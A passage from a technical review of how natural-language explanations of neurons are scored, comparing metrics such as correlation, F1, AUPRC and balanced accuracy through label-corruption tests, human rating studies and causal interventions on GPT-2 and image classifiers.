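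| Balanced accuracy | −¼ | −0.25 | −0.25 | −γ / [2(1 − γ)] | −0.0556 | −0.0005 |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | −γ / [2(2 − γ)] | −0.0263 | −0.00025 | −¼ | −0.25 | −0.25 |

As the concept frequency γ goes to zero, the change in accuracy goes to zero in both tests. The change in balanced accuracy goes to zero when labels are added, and the change in inverse balanced accuracy goes to zero when labels are removed. F1 and IoU each fall by an amount that does not depend on γ.

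The metrics differ because their formulas have different denominators. The number of corrupted labels is proportional to the concept's frequency γ. F1 and IoU divide by numbers of active or labelled inputs, which are also proportional to γ, so γ cancels. Accuracy divides by the total number of inputs, most of which lack the concept when γ is small.

Balanced accuracy was designed for data with few positives, so its failure is less obvious. Suppose a unit fires on 10,000 of 100,000 inputs, and the concept labels match those inputs exactly. Doubling the labels adds 10,000 false ones to the 90,000 silent inputs, so half of all the labels are wrong. Accuracy on silent inputs drops to 88.9%, and the average with the 100% on active inputs is 94.4%. If the unit fires on only 100 inputs, doubling the labels still makes half of them wrong, but the 100 false labels are spread over 99,900 silent inputs.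 Accuracy there is still 99.9%, and the average is 99.95%.

At the threshold of 0.001, balanced accuracy fails the extra labels test when γ is below about 0.2%. Many SAE features are much rarer than that. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that metrics fail mainly because they handle rare concepts poorly, which agrees with older statistical advice against using accuracy and AUC on imbalanced data.

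They also simulated the ideal unit at five frequencies from 0.0001 to 0.499, with 500,000 inputs and 1,000 repetitions each. The highest frequency is just under one half because the labels of a concept that covers more than half of the inputs cannot be doubled. The simulated averages agree with the closed forms. At a frequency of 0.001, accuracy should fall by exactly 0.001 under extra labels. This equals the threshold, so whether accuracy passed depended on chance, and it passed in 48.4% of the runs.

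### How much the settings matter

The same coincidence affects real networks. Each ImageNet class covers 0.1% of the images, so accuracy should fall by about 0.001 for a good class neuron when its labels double. In the extra labels test on ViT-B-16, the Decrease Acc for accuracy was 99.9% with ε at 0.0001, 61.5% at 0.001 and 6.3% at 0.01. Changing the number of added labels has a similar effect. With ε at 0.001, the Decrease Acc for accuracy was 16% when the concept grew by a third, 63% when it doubled and 99.9% when it tripled.

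Oikarinen and colleagues describe the tests as insensitive to these settings, which is fair for the overall verdicts, since accuracy still scored 0% in the missing labels test at all three sizes they tried. But when a metric's fall is close to ε, its percentage depends more on the choice of ε than on the metric.

They also replaced the random labels with real categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy. For missing labels they used the concept's largest subclass, and for extra labels they used its smallest superclass. Every metric stayed on the same side of the 90% line, which is good evidence that random labels can stand in for real narrowing and broadening. But balanced accuracy rose from 0% with random extra labels to 64.5% with real superclasses.

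The closed form offers a likely explanation. At γ = 0.001, doubling the concept lowers balanced accuracy by 0.0005, which is below the threshold. If a superclass contains ten classes of equal size, r is 9 and the fall is 0.0045. Many real superclasses are more than twice as large as the class, so the damage is easier to detect.

### A definition without a fixed threshold

To remove the dependence on ε, Oikarinen and colleagues propose another definition for the ideal unit. A metric passes if

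there is an ε > 0 such that, for every γ > 0, Δs < −ε

A single margin has to work for every frequency, so it isn't enough for the score to fall a little each time. Accuracy fails because it falls by γ under extra labels, and γ can be smaller than any given margin. F1 passes because it always falls by one third, so any margin below that works.

Simulation can't prove that a metric passes under this definition, because it covers a finite number of frequencies and the fall might disappear at an untested one. A proof needs a formula for Δs as a function of γ, which the paper derives only for the binary metrics. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore kept the fixed threshold for their experiments.

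For the ideal unit, however, the same four frequencies also give formulas for several of the other metrics. The paper doesn't include these, but they match its simulated averages closely once correlation and cosine similarity are rescaled:

| Metric | Score after missing labels | Score after extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | √[(1 − γ) / (2 − γ)] | √[(1 − 2γ) / (2 − 2γ)] |
| Cosine similarity | 1/√2 | 1/√2 |
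| AUPRC | (1 + γ) / 2 | ½ |
| Inverse AUPRC | ½ | ½ + γ |

Cosine similarity always falls from 1 to about 0.71 after either test, and correlation is never higher than that. Both metrics therefore pass the definition without a threshold.

AUPRC passes for concept frequencies γ up to one half. Beyond that, its fall under missing labels keeps shrinking toward zero as γ approaches 1, so it doesn't strictly satisfy a condition that covers every γ. This hardly matters in practice, since few people want to explain a unit that is almost always on. Inverse AUPRC has the same problem at a lower frequency, because its fall under extra labels is ½ − γ, which approaches zero as γ approaches one half. This explains why inverse AUPRC did well on rare concepts in the simulations but failed at a frequency of 0.499.

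### When the explanation is already poor

So far the starting explanation has been perfect or at least good. Real explanations often aren't good, as OpenAI's scores for GPT-2 showed, and when they aren't, a metric that passes both tests can move in the wrong direction.

Under extra labels, F1 changes from 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) to

(2TP + 2q·FN) / (2TP + FP + FN + q·FN + q·TN)

The new labels add 2q·FN to the numerator and q(FN + TN) to the denominator. A fraction rises if the ratio of the two additions is higher than the fraction itself, so F1 rises when

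2·FN / (FN + TN) > F1

FN / (FN + TN) is the share of unlabelled inputs that activate the unit. F1 therefore rises whenever it starts below twice that share. For a perfect explanation the share is zero, so F1 can only fall.

The paper gives no numerical example of this condition, but one is easy to construct. Suppose 0.1% of the inputs are both active and labelled, 5% are active but unlabelled, and no labelled input is silent. The explanation is correct wherever it applies, but it covers only about one in 50 of the inputs that activate the unit. Twice the active share of the unlabelled inputs is about 0.100, well above the starting F1 of 0.0385. With 100,000 inputs, about 5 of the 100 new labels fall on active inputs by chance and the other 95 on silent ones.

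| | Before | After doubling the labels at random |
|---|---|---|
| Active and labelled (TP) | 100 | 105 |
| Active, unlabelled (FN) | 5,000 | 4,995 |
| Silent but labelled (FP) | 0 | 95 |
| Silent, unlabelled (TN) | 94,900 | 94,805 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.525 |
| Recall | 0.0196 | 0.0206 |
| F1 | 0.0385 | 0.0396 |
| IoU | 0.0196 | 0.0202 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.136 | 0.096 |

F1 has gone up even though nearly half of the labels are now wrong. The small gain in recall outweighs the large drop in precision because F1 is a harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the lower of the two values. IoU rises too, because it always ranks explanations in the same order as F1.

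The problem is worse for an explanation that matches every input. Its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.051, which gives an F1 of 0.097, two and a half times the score of the narrow but correct explanation. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) proves a related result about classifiers. If a classifier gives every example the same score, and so has no information, predicting "positive" for everything maximises its expected F1.

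How much this matters depends on how often the unit fires. For a unit that is active on 0.1% of inputs, F1 can rise only if it starts below about 0.002, which is too low for anyone to trust the explanation. Units that fire often are a bigger concern. Suppose a unit is active on 40% of inputs and an explanation labels 5% of all inputs, all of which activate the unit. The explanation then covers one in eight of the inputs that activate the unit. Randomly labeling another 5% of inputs raises F1 from 0.22 to 0.27, so someone comparing several mediocre explanations of that unit could easily choose the noisier one.

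Balanced accuracy has the opposite weakness. It falls, as it should, for any explanation that does better than guessing, but often by too little to notice. In the example with 100,000 inputs, it falls by about 0.00001. According to the paper's conditions, it can rise in either test only if it starts below 0.5, the score expected from guessing.

Correlation avoids F1's problem. The added labels are random and don't depend on the unit, so on average the new correlation equals the old one multiplied by the correlation between the original and corrupted labels. For a rare concept, that factor is about 0.71 in both tests, so a positive correlation shrinks however poor the explanation is. If the original correlation is below about 0.007, though, the drop is too small to meet the threshold.

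*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses Pearson correlation in a study with human raters because it passes these two tests. Rating errors had an effect like that of the extra labels test, but much more severe. On clear concepts such as "lizard", about 13% of individual ratings were wrong. If a concept is present in 100 of 100,000 images and one rater labels each image with that error rate, about 13,000 images get a false positive label and 13 of the 100 images with the concept are labeled as lacking it. Even a perfect explanation would then have a correlation of only about 0.07. To reduce the effect of these errors, the researchers collected several ratings per image and combined them with Bayes' rule, starting from either a low prior probability that the concept is present or an image model's estimate. This needed about a fifth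 as many ratings for the same accuracy.

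## How eighteen metrics performed on the two label tests

Oikarinen and colleagues ran the missing and extra labels tests on 18 metrics, with units from seven networks in eight settings.

| Network | Data | Units |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | ImageNet (photos of objects) | 1,400 output units for classes and superclasses |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 2,048 hidden units |
| ResNet-18 | Places365 (photos of scenes) | 365 output units |
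| ResNet-18 | Places365 | 512 hidden units |
| Concept bottleneck model | CUB200 (photos of birds) | 112 concept units |
| CLIP ViT-B-32 | CUB200 | 112 linear probes |
| GPT-2-small | Web text | 500 output units |
| GPT-2-XL | Web text | 500 output units |

A concept bottleneck model is a classifier in which the units of one layer are trained to detect named concepts, in this case details such as wing colour. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a network's activations, trained to detect one concept. In the two GPT-2 models, each output unit predicts one of the 500 most common tokens.

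Both tests need a correct concept to corrupt. For an output unit, this is the class or token the unit predicts, and for a bird unit, it is the concept the unit learned. Hidden units have no such concept, so the researchers compared every class and superclass with the unit's top 0.5% of activations and used the one with the highest IoU. This gives IoU and F1 an advantage on hidden units, because the chosen concept already has the highest score of any candidate on both metrics.

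### Results

Each percentage below is the share of real units whose score fell, averaged over the eight settings. The pass mark is 90% in both tests, for real and simulated units alike.

| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Passes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Passes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Passes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Passes |
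| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Passes |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | Fails extra labels |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | Fails extra labels |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | Fails extra labels |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fails missing labels |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | 64.2% | 99.5% | Fails missing labels |
| Inverse AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% | Fails missing labels |
| MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% | Fails missing labels |
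| Correlation, top-and-random | 87.8% | 60.3% | Fails both |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fails both |
| Spearman correlation | 64.0% | 49.2% | Fails both |
| Spearman, top-and-random | 80.0% | 59.8% | Fails both |
| WPMI | 95.9% | 58.8% | Borderline |
| Inverse AUPRC | 99.2% | 95.6% | Borderline |

The verdicts match the paper's except in two rows. Oikarinen and colleagues list correlation with top-and-random sampling as failing only the extra labels test, but its score of 87.8% on the missing labels test is also below their passing threshold. They don't place the top-and-random version of Spearman correlation in any of their groups.

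Metrics that fail the extra labels test favour overly broad explanations, while those that fail the missing labels test favour overly narrow ones. Accuracy and Spearman correlation do poorly on both tests because most inputs neither activate the unit nor contain the concept, and these inputs largely determine the score.

### Why AUC, MAD and top-and-random sampling fail

With zero-or-one labels, AUC is the same as balanced accuracy, which barely changes when extra labels are added to a rare concept. The bird data show the effect of rarity, because every concept there covers at least 5% of the images. AUC reached 100% and 91% on the extra-labels test in the two bird settings, but only 30% to 59% in the other six.

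The results for balanced accuracy match the algebra even more closely. If all 365 Places classes are equally common, doubling the labels of an ideal unit should lower balanced accuracy by 0.0014, just over the threshold of 0.001. For the rarer ImageNet classes, it should fall by 0.0005, which is below the threshold. Balanced accuracy detected the extra labels on 99.4% of the Places output units and on none of the ImageNet class units.

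Removing half the labels hardly changes MAD. The mean activation on labelled inputs stays roughly the same, because a random half of the dog photos activates a dog unit about as strongly as all of them do. The mean on unlabelled inputs rises a little, because the dogs that lost their labels now count as non-dogs. For an ideal unit that fires at 1 or 0 and a concept present in a fraction γ of inputs, this mean rises from 0 to γ / (2 − γ), or 0.0005 when the concept is in one input out of 1,000. MAD's score fell on 95% and 96% of the bird units, but on 45% to 50% of the units in the other six settings, about what noise alone would give.

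Top-and-random sampling causes a different problem, since correlation passes both tests when it uses the whole dataset. For an ideal unit, an extra label can lower the score only if it falls on one of the 50 sampled inputs, and it will almost always be among the 25 random ones. Each random input carries a false label with probability γ, so the chance that at least one of the 25 does is 1 − (1 − γ)²⁵. This matches the simulations well:

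| Concept frequency | Chance of a false label in the random half | Simulated runs in which the score fell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 92.8% | 92.8% |
| 0.01 | 22.2% | 22.6% |
| 0.001 | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| 0.0001 | 0.2% | 0.1% |

For a rare concept, the sample nearly always looks the same before and after the damage. OpenAI's simulation scores for GPT-2 used this kind of sampling. Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that some of OpenAI's explanations with very high correlations had relatively low F1 scores, and Oikarinen and colleagues think the sampling is the reason.

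### Behind the averages

An average over eight settings can hide a failure in one of them. These are the lowest results for the five metrics that pass:

| Metric | Lowest on missing labels | Lowest on extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 97.47% (GPT-2-small) | 99.42% (Places output units) |
| Cosine similarity | 97.47% (GPT-2-small) | 97.20% (CLIP probes) |
| AUPRC | 84.44% (Places output units) | 97.98% (Places output units) |
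| F1 | 56.77% (Places output units) | 98.85% (Places output units) |
| IoU | 56.77% (Places output units) | 98.85% (Places output units) |

If the 90% rule applied to each setting separately, only correlation and cosine similarity would pass. On the Places output units, F1 and IoU did little better than chance.

The likely cause is the cutoff α, which sets how many inputs count as active. For output units, the researchers tuned α for each metric on a small validation sample. The Places results look like those from an α so small that only about five images per unit count as active. Suppose a class has 100 images, including all five active ones. F1 starts at 2·5 / (5 + 100) = 0.095. Deleting half the labels leaves about 50, of which 2.5 on average are on active images, so F1 falls to about 0.091. This expected fall is only 0.004, while one extra surviving label on an active image raises F1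 by about 0.036, so chance mostly determines whether F1 rises or falls in a single draw.

The same five images can be used to predict how other metrics behave. Recall falls unless all five labels remain, which has a 1 in 32 chance. AUPRC, which here is roughly recall times precision, rises only if at least four remain.

| Metric | Predicted share of falls with five active images | Reported |
|---|---|---|
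| Recall | 97% | 95.7% |
| Precision | about 50% | 48.1% |
| F1 | about 50% | 56.8% |
| AUPRC | 81% | 84.4% |

This is an inference from the percentages, but it is supported by the hidden units of the same network, where α was fixed at 0.005 and F1 fell on 99.8% of the units. So the failure doesn't come from the F1 formula, and averaging over many draws would probably have prevented it. Still, anyone who uses F1 or IoU has to choose a cutoff α, which correlation doesn't need, and a value that works well for ranking explanations can make the score almost insensitive to missing labels.

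WPMI depends even more on its parameters, especially λ, the size of its penalty for common concepts. When the labels of an ideal unit double, the score loses λ·log 2 for each active input. With a small λ the loss is too small to detect, and with λ at zero extra labels affect neither WPMI nor recall. On the extra labels test, WPMI scored nearly 100% in three settings, 0% in three others, and 92% and 79% on the bird data. Even within one network, ViT-B-16, it scored 99.7% on the output units when superclasses were included and 0% on the class units alone. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend against using WPMI because a good λ is hard to choose in practice.

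Inverse AUPRC, which struggles with common concepts, had its lowest result on extra labels on the CLIP probes for birds, at 73.8%.

### Varying the tests

The researchers repeated the tests on ViT-B-16 with different settings to see whether the verdicts would change.

They tried changes of other sizes, removing a quarter or two thirds of the labels instead of half, and adding a third as many or twice as many instead of an equal number. Correlation stayed above 99% and F1 above 92%. Recall fell to 75% on missing labels when a quarter of the labels were removed. This again fits five active images, since all five labels then have a 24% chance (0.75⁵) of surviving. Recall already fails the extra labels test, so its overall result didn't change.

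Raising the threshold ε from 0.0001 to 0.01 made little difference to the metrics that pass, but balanced accuracy's score on extra labels fell from 99.8% to 23.1% at 0.001 and 3.8% at 0.01. With ε at 0.0001, balanced accuracy would have passed both tests on this network, though it would still fail on rarer concepts.

**Number of draws.** Averaging over 100 random draws per unit instead of one raised F1 only from 95.8% to 97.7% on missing labels.

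The WordNet variation used real categories, with 400 superclass units for the missing labels test and 1,000 class units for the extra labels test. Oikarinen and colleagues call the results "essentially identical" to those with random labels.

| Metric | Missing: random | Missing: real subclass | Extra: random | Extra: real superclass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.6% |
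| AUPRC | 99.2% | 96.8% | 100% | 99.4% |
| F1 | 97.4% | 91.8% | 100% | 99.8% |
| IoU | 96.8% | 91.6% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 99.5% | 97.4% | 0% | 64.5% |
| AUC | 99.2% | 97.1% | 17.5% | 52.1% |
| Accuracy | 44.7% | 31.3% | 46.1% | 71.4% |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 100% | 99.2% | 47.5% | 70.1% |

The claim is right about which metrics pass, but too strong about the percentages. On the extra labels test, AUC's percentage tripled and balanced accuracy's rose even more when real categories that were too broad replaced random labels. Random labels therefore understate how well these metrics do against such categories.

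The results on the missing labels test shift the other way for F1 and IoU, possibly because the largest subclass sometimes contains most of the original concept, which leaves little change to detect. The percentages imply about 380 test units, so seven more failures would have brought F1 down to the 90% threshold. The variation covers only the output units of one image classifier, whose categories come from a tidy hierarchy.

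Since F1 combines two metrics that each fail one test, the researchers also tried the harmonic mean of other pairs. Balanced accuracy combined with its inverse version passed both tests on the ideal units, on ViT-B-16 and on the hidden units of ResNet-50, though it only narrowly passed the missing labels test on ResNet-50, with 90.8%. AUC combined with inverse AUC passed on the ideal units but reached only 89.1% on the same ResNet-50 test. Recall combined with AUC still failed the extra labels test, because two metrics with the same bias don't correct each other.

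### Picking out the correct explanation

A metric that passes the label tests responds to damaged labels, but it may still fail to pick the correct explanation from a list of candidates. Oikarinen and colleagues tested this second ability separately, on units with a known function. They scored every pairing of a unit with a candidate explanation, then ranked the pairs. Their measure, meta-AUPRC, is the area under the precision-recall curve for finding the correct pairs in this ranking. It is 1 if every correct pair scores above every incorrect one, and close to 0 for random scores.

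This comparison covered ten settings, seven with labels from the datasets and three with labels from SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a text matches an image. The table shows the average and two of the ImageNet settings, which differ only in whether the units and explanations include superclasses such as "animal".

| Metric | Average of ten settings | ImageNet classes | Classes and superclasses |
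|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.8765 | 0.9998 | 0.9399 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.8666 | 0.9998 | 0.9037 |
| AUPRC | 0.8406 | 0.9989 | 0.8839 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.8140 | 0.9989 | 0.8759 |
| Precision | 0.8039 | 0.9989 | 0.8592 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.7979 | 0.9989 | 0.7463 |
| AUC | 0.7652 | 0.9974 | 0.7139 |
| Inverse AUC | 0.7569 | 0.9415 | 0.8120 |
| MAD | 0.6952 | 0.9994 | 0.1866 |
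| Recall | 0.6722 | 0.9989 | 0.0832 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 0.6606 | 0.9993 | 0.4365 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.0853 | 0.0023 | 0.0125 |

The metrics that pass the label tests rank highest, but F1 beats precision by only 0.01 on average, partly because some settings don't distinguish between the binary metrics. Every ImageNet class has the same number of images, and a fixed α gives every unit the same number of active images. The number of true positives then determines the numbers of false positives, false negatives and true negatives, so recall, precision, F1 and accuracy all rank the pairs in the same order, and all four scored 0.9989.

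Adding superclasses removes this tie. Recall falls from 0.9989 to 0.0832 because, as with the pet neuron, it scores "animal" as highly as the correct explanation. This problem would not show up in a benchmark whose candidates are all equally broad.

Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that correlation and cosine similarity do well because they use the full range of activations, while turning activations into zeros and ones discards information.

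The top of the ranking also depends on where the labels come from. Correlation beat AUPRC in all seven settings with dataset labels, but AUPRC came first in all three with SigLIP labels. With superclasses included, AUPRC scored 0.7511 on SigLIP labels and correlation 0.7027. Researchers who rely on a model's labels, as most have to, can't assume correlation is the best choice for ranking explanations.

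### Cosine similarity and a constant

Cosine similarity passes both label tests and comes second in the comparison, but it is sensitive to adding a constant to every activation. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation of the concept units in the bird model, its meta-AUPRC fell from 0.8985 to 0.0443, while every other metric's stayed exactly the same. This is a serious flaw because the shift doesn't change which images activate a unit more than others, and the next layer could cancel it by adjusting its biases.

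Adding a large constant makes the activation vector nearly flat. The cosine similarity between a flat vector and a zero-or-one concept vector is √γ, where γ is the fraction of images that contain the concept. A concept in 40% of the images then scores about 0.63 and a concept in 5% scores about 0.22, whatever the unit responds to, so the most common concept gets the highest score for every unit.

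The paper's table has the figures above, but its text gives a fall from 99.07% to 0.93%. Both versions show a near-total failure, but the table is more likely to be right because the main results list the same 0.8985 for these units. The percentages in the text equal 106 out of 107 and 1 out of 107, and about 107 bird concepts were left after the validation sample, so they may be based on a count of units rather than meta-AUPRC.

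Pearson correlation avoids the problem because it subtracts the means first. On their 2025 workshop poster, Oikarinen and colleagues recommend correlation, AUPRC, F1 and IoU, but not cosine similarity.

### How far the results reach

Oikarinen and colleagues are more confident in the label tests than in the meta-AUPRC comparison, because the label tests gave similar results for output and hidden units and the algebra for rare concepts doesn't depend on the kind of data. The meta-AUPRC comparison requires units with a known function, which are mostly output units, and hidden units may differ from these systematically.

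None of the settings includes sparse autoencoder features, although these are now a common target for explanations. Metrics that struggle with rare concepts would probably do worse on these features. The language model experiments also cover only units whose correct explanation is a single token, so they don't test explanations that depend on context.

The main practical obstacle to using correlation is the cost of labeling the whole dataset, which recall does not require. Oikarinen and colleagues suggested that evaluators could still show raters more of the inputs that activate the neuron, as top-and-random sampling does, if they correct the score for the uneven sampling.

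### Making human evaluation affordable

In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) developed this idea into a method for crowdsourced studies. They estimate that labelling 50,000 images for one explanation costs about $600, and that a study of a few thousand neurons could cost around $1 million. Their method requires fewer images and fewer ratings per image.

To choose the images, they first let SigLIP estimate which ones contain the concept. An image's contribution to the correlation is the product of its activation and its concept value, each measured from the mean in standard deviations. The method favours images for which this product is large in either direction:

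q(x) = 0.8 · q_SigLIP(x) + 0.2 · p(x)

Here q(x) is the probability of drawing image x, q_SigLIP is proportional to the size of the estimated product, and p is the uniform probability. Each drawn image gets the weight p(x) / q(x), so an image that is 20 times as likely to be drawn as under uniform sampling counts one twentieth as much. Top-and-random sampling leaves out this correction. The uniform part ensures that every image can be drawn and that no weight exceeds five.

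To handle rating errors, the method combines several ratings with Bayes' rule, as in the 2025 study with human raters. Suppose three raters are each wrong 23% of the time and the concept has a prior probability of 5%. If all three say yes, the probability that the concept is present is about 66%. If only two say yes, it is about 15%, although a majority vote would count the concept as present.

The 23% comes from a validation study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, with ten units, 600 images per unit and nine raters per image. Oikarinen and colleagues had measured 13% on five units in their 2025 study, the first version of this work. In the earlier example of a concept in 100 of 100,000 images, a rate of 23% instead of 13% would lower a perfect explanation's correlation from about 0.07 to about 0.04.

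The estimated savings also shrank between the two versions. In the first, Oikarinen and colleagues claimed to need 30 times fewer images and 5 times fewer ratings, for a cost reduction of about 150 times. In the final version, they report 13 times fewer images and 3 times fewer ratings, for a reduction of about 40 times. This cut the cost of their main study from about $90,000 to $2,160.

That study covered 100 units in each of two ImageNet classifiers, with explanations from five methods. Three raters judged 180 images for each explanation. Linear Explanations did best overall, probably because it was the only method designed to fit the whole range of activations. Two recent methods that use language models, MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, did no better than simpler ones. *Beyond Top Activations* attributes this partly to their focus on the most activating images, which makes their explanations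 too specific. The best average correlations were only about 0.2.

The comparison between methods isn't fully independent of SigLIP. The winning version of Linear Explanations learned its explanations from SigLIP's labels, and SigLIP was also used to select the images and set the prior for the ratings. With a uniform prior, Linear Explanations still had the highest score on both networks, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect, an older method based on the image-text model CLIP, was no longer statistically significant on either (p = 0.06 and p = 0.43).

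## Inputs built to test what an explanation claims

The probing dataset limits how well an explanation can be tested. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how misleading a single dataset can be. They looked up the sentences that most activated one neuron in the last layer of BERT, a language model from Google. The top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia opened with a date and described a historical event, and those from novels described people pulling documents and walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets.

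Other neurons behaved the same way. Two annotators agreed that 80% of the sets of ten most activating sentences had a pattern, compared with 14% of randomly drawn sets, but a neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. Random directions in activation space looked as meaningful as neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues advise researchers to test on several datasets. Oikarinen and colleagues think another cause is that the annotators looked only at the most activating sentences and so measured something like recall.

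Testing on more datasets helps, but they may still lack the inputs that would show that an explanation is wrong. The alternative is to work out what the explanation predicts, then build or search for inputs that test those predictions.

### Sentences for and against GPT-4's explanations

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) used such inputs to test GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL. OpenAI had called these explanations "imperfect". The researchers drew 300 at random from the roughly 1,700 with a simulation score of at least 0.8, which were the top 0.6% by OpenAI's measure.

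They read each explanation as a strict claim that the neuron's activation is above zero on every string the explanation covers and on no others. This claim can fail in two ways, and each needs its own test sentences.

- **The neuron is silent when it should fire (a false positive).** GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and wrote a sentence around each one. The researchers then checked whether the neuron fired on those words.
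- **The neuron fires when it should be silent (a false negative).** The researchers searched a large corpus for strings that activate the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each string fitted the explanation.

They checked the sentences by hand and found more than 95% of them valid. Most mistakes involved spelling, because GPT-3.5 processes tokens rather than individual letters. A simple program could catch these mistakes. They removed the remaining errors and any sentence where the explanation was too vague to give a clear answer.

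Precision is the share of strings fitting the explanation that activate the neuron, and recall is the share of activating strings that fit the explanation. A string's activation is the neuron's highest activation on any of its tokens.

The 300 explanations had a mean precision of 0.64, a mean recall of 0.50 and a mean F1 of 0.56. When Huang and colleagues paired explanations with random neurons, F1 was 0.00, so GPT-4's explanations do contain real information. But about a third of the strings that should have activated a neuron didn't, and half of the strings that did activate it didn't fit the explanation. These are some of the errors:

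| Explanation | Fires correctly | Silent but should fire | Fires but should be silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-digit years | Castro taking power in 1959 | A re-entry in 2003 | Revamping a website |
| Reflexive pronouns | "themselves" | "herself" | Twisting a doorknob |
| Colour-related words | Violet and pink in the sky | Magenta in a garden | Opening a bakery |

The cutoff at zero, which counts even a very weak activation as firing, does not fully explain the low scores. When the researchers trained a linear probe on each neuron, which in effect lets the cutoff move, the mean F1 rose only to 0.60. Probes on 16 neurons with similar explanations reached 0.73, but probes on 16 random neurons reached 0.69, so most of that gain came from the training rather than the explanations.

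Some errors followed a pattern. A neuron explained as "days of the week" fired on days only when they followed the word "on", and it also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" in that position. Another neuron was explained as "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". The researchers wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in one adjective, such as a minor and a major turning point, and this neuron fired about equally on both. In a manual review of 100 explanations with false negatives, at least six involved opposites like these. But in most cases the neuron fired on something coherent but unrelated to the explanation, which suggests that it responds to several concepts.

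Vague wording in the explanations limits any such test. More than 30% of OpenAI's explanations contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear whether "pizza and related food items" includes all Italian food. It is also unclear whether "Sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" predicts that the neuron fires on question marks. Labeling the test inputs for scoring requires deciding such cases, and here GPT-3.5 mostly made those decisions.

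### Why a score of 0.8 can go with a low F1

OpenAI's score is a correlation over ten texts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is explained as "year 2000 and 2001". If the test sentences use both years equally, the explanation's precision is 0.5. OpenAI's score can reflect the error only if one of the five random texts contains "2001". If one text in 1,000 does, the chance of this is about 0.5%, and otherwise the explanation can get a perfect correlation. Correlation with top-and-random sampling fails the extra labels test for the same reason.

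The example covers only false positives, but the low recall probably has a related cause. OpenAI says a score above 0.8 means that the explanation accounts for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior". If the neuron also fires weakly on other things, those won't appear in the five top texts. They might appear in the random texts, but a few weak activations hardly change a correlation that five very strong ones dominate.

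Across the 300 neurons, F1 and OpenAI's score had a correlation of −0.1, so among the top explanations, a higher published score was no sign of a better F1. This doesn't show that the published scores are worthless in general, because all 300 lay between 0.8 and 1, and correlations tend to be weak when one variable has so narrow a range.

### Swapping activations between sentences

A neuron can respond to a concept without the network using that response. Huang and colleagues therefore added a causal test based on interchange interventions, in which the network processes one input while a neuron keeps the activation it had on another.

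Suppose the explanation is "years". The researchers run GPT-2 XL on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation. They then run the model on "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded value. If the neuron represents the year, the model should now output 2001. If it still outputs 2024, the neuron doesn't represent the year in a form that the model uses for this task. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of 256 such pairs in which the output changes as predicted. The researchers used only words for which the model already solved the task, so a failure couldn't be due to the model being unable to do it.

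They chose six broad concepts, such as numbers, verbs and locations, and wrote two tasks for each. These concepts cover about 80,000 of OpenAI's explanations. Because single neurons might have too little effect, they swapped groups of neurons, from the top 1% in a ranking up to all of them. They compared three rankings: one by GPT-4's explanation score for the concept, one random, and one by how strongly neurons responded to the concept's words and not to other words in the test inputs.

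The neurons that GPT-4's explanations picked out had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones. They had more effect than random ones only for numbers, and even there the explanations did far worse than ranking neurons by measured response. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the strongest measured response accounted for 80% of the causal effect. The researchers found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour as predicted.

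This result counts against using the explanations to decide which neurons to edit. It is less clear whether it counts against the explanations themselves, because they describe which inputs activate a neuron, and such a description can be right even if the neuron has little effect on the chosen task. The ranking by measured response also had an advantage, since it used the test inputs. But its success does show that some neurons had a causal role and that selecting neurons by their explanations missed them.

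### Images generated from the explanation

*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) presents a similar test for image networks. It adds the explanation, such as "submarine", to a prompt like "realistic photo of a close up of" and uses a text-to-image model to generate 50 images. It then compares the unit's activations on these images with its activations on a control set of ordinary photographs, usually the validation images of ImageNet or Places365.

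The first score, which CoSy calls AUC, is the share of pairs in which the generated image activates the unit more than the control image. It is the same as inverse AUC, except that ties count as zero instead of half. The second score is MAD divided by the standard deviation of activations on the control images, so doubling all the activations no longer changes the score.

Kopf and colleagues ran several sanity checks of their own. In the most direct one, they took 50 output units from each of four ImageNet classifiers and compared each unit's true class name with a randomly chosen one.

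| Network | AUC, true | AUC, random | MAD, true | MAD, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 6.46 | −0.11 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 7.11 | −0.19 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.99 | 0.48 | 7.74 | −0.06 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 13.12 | 0.09 |

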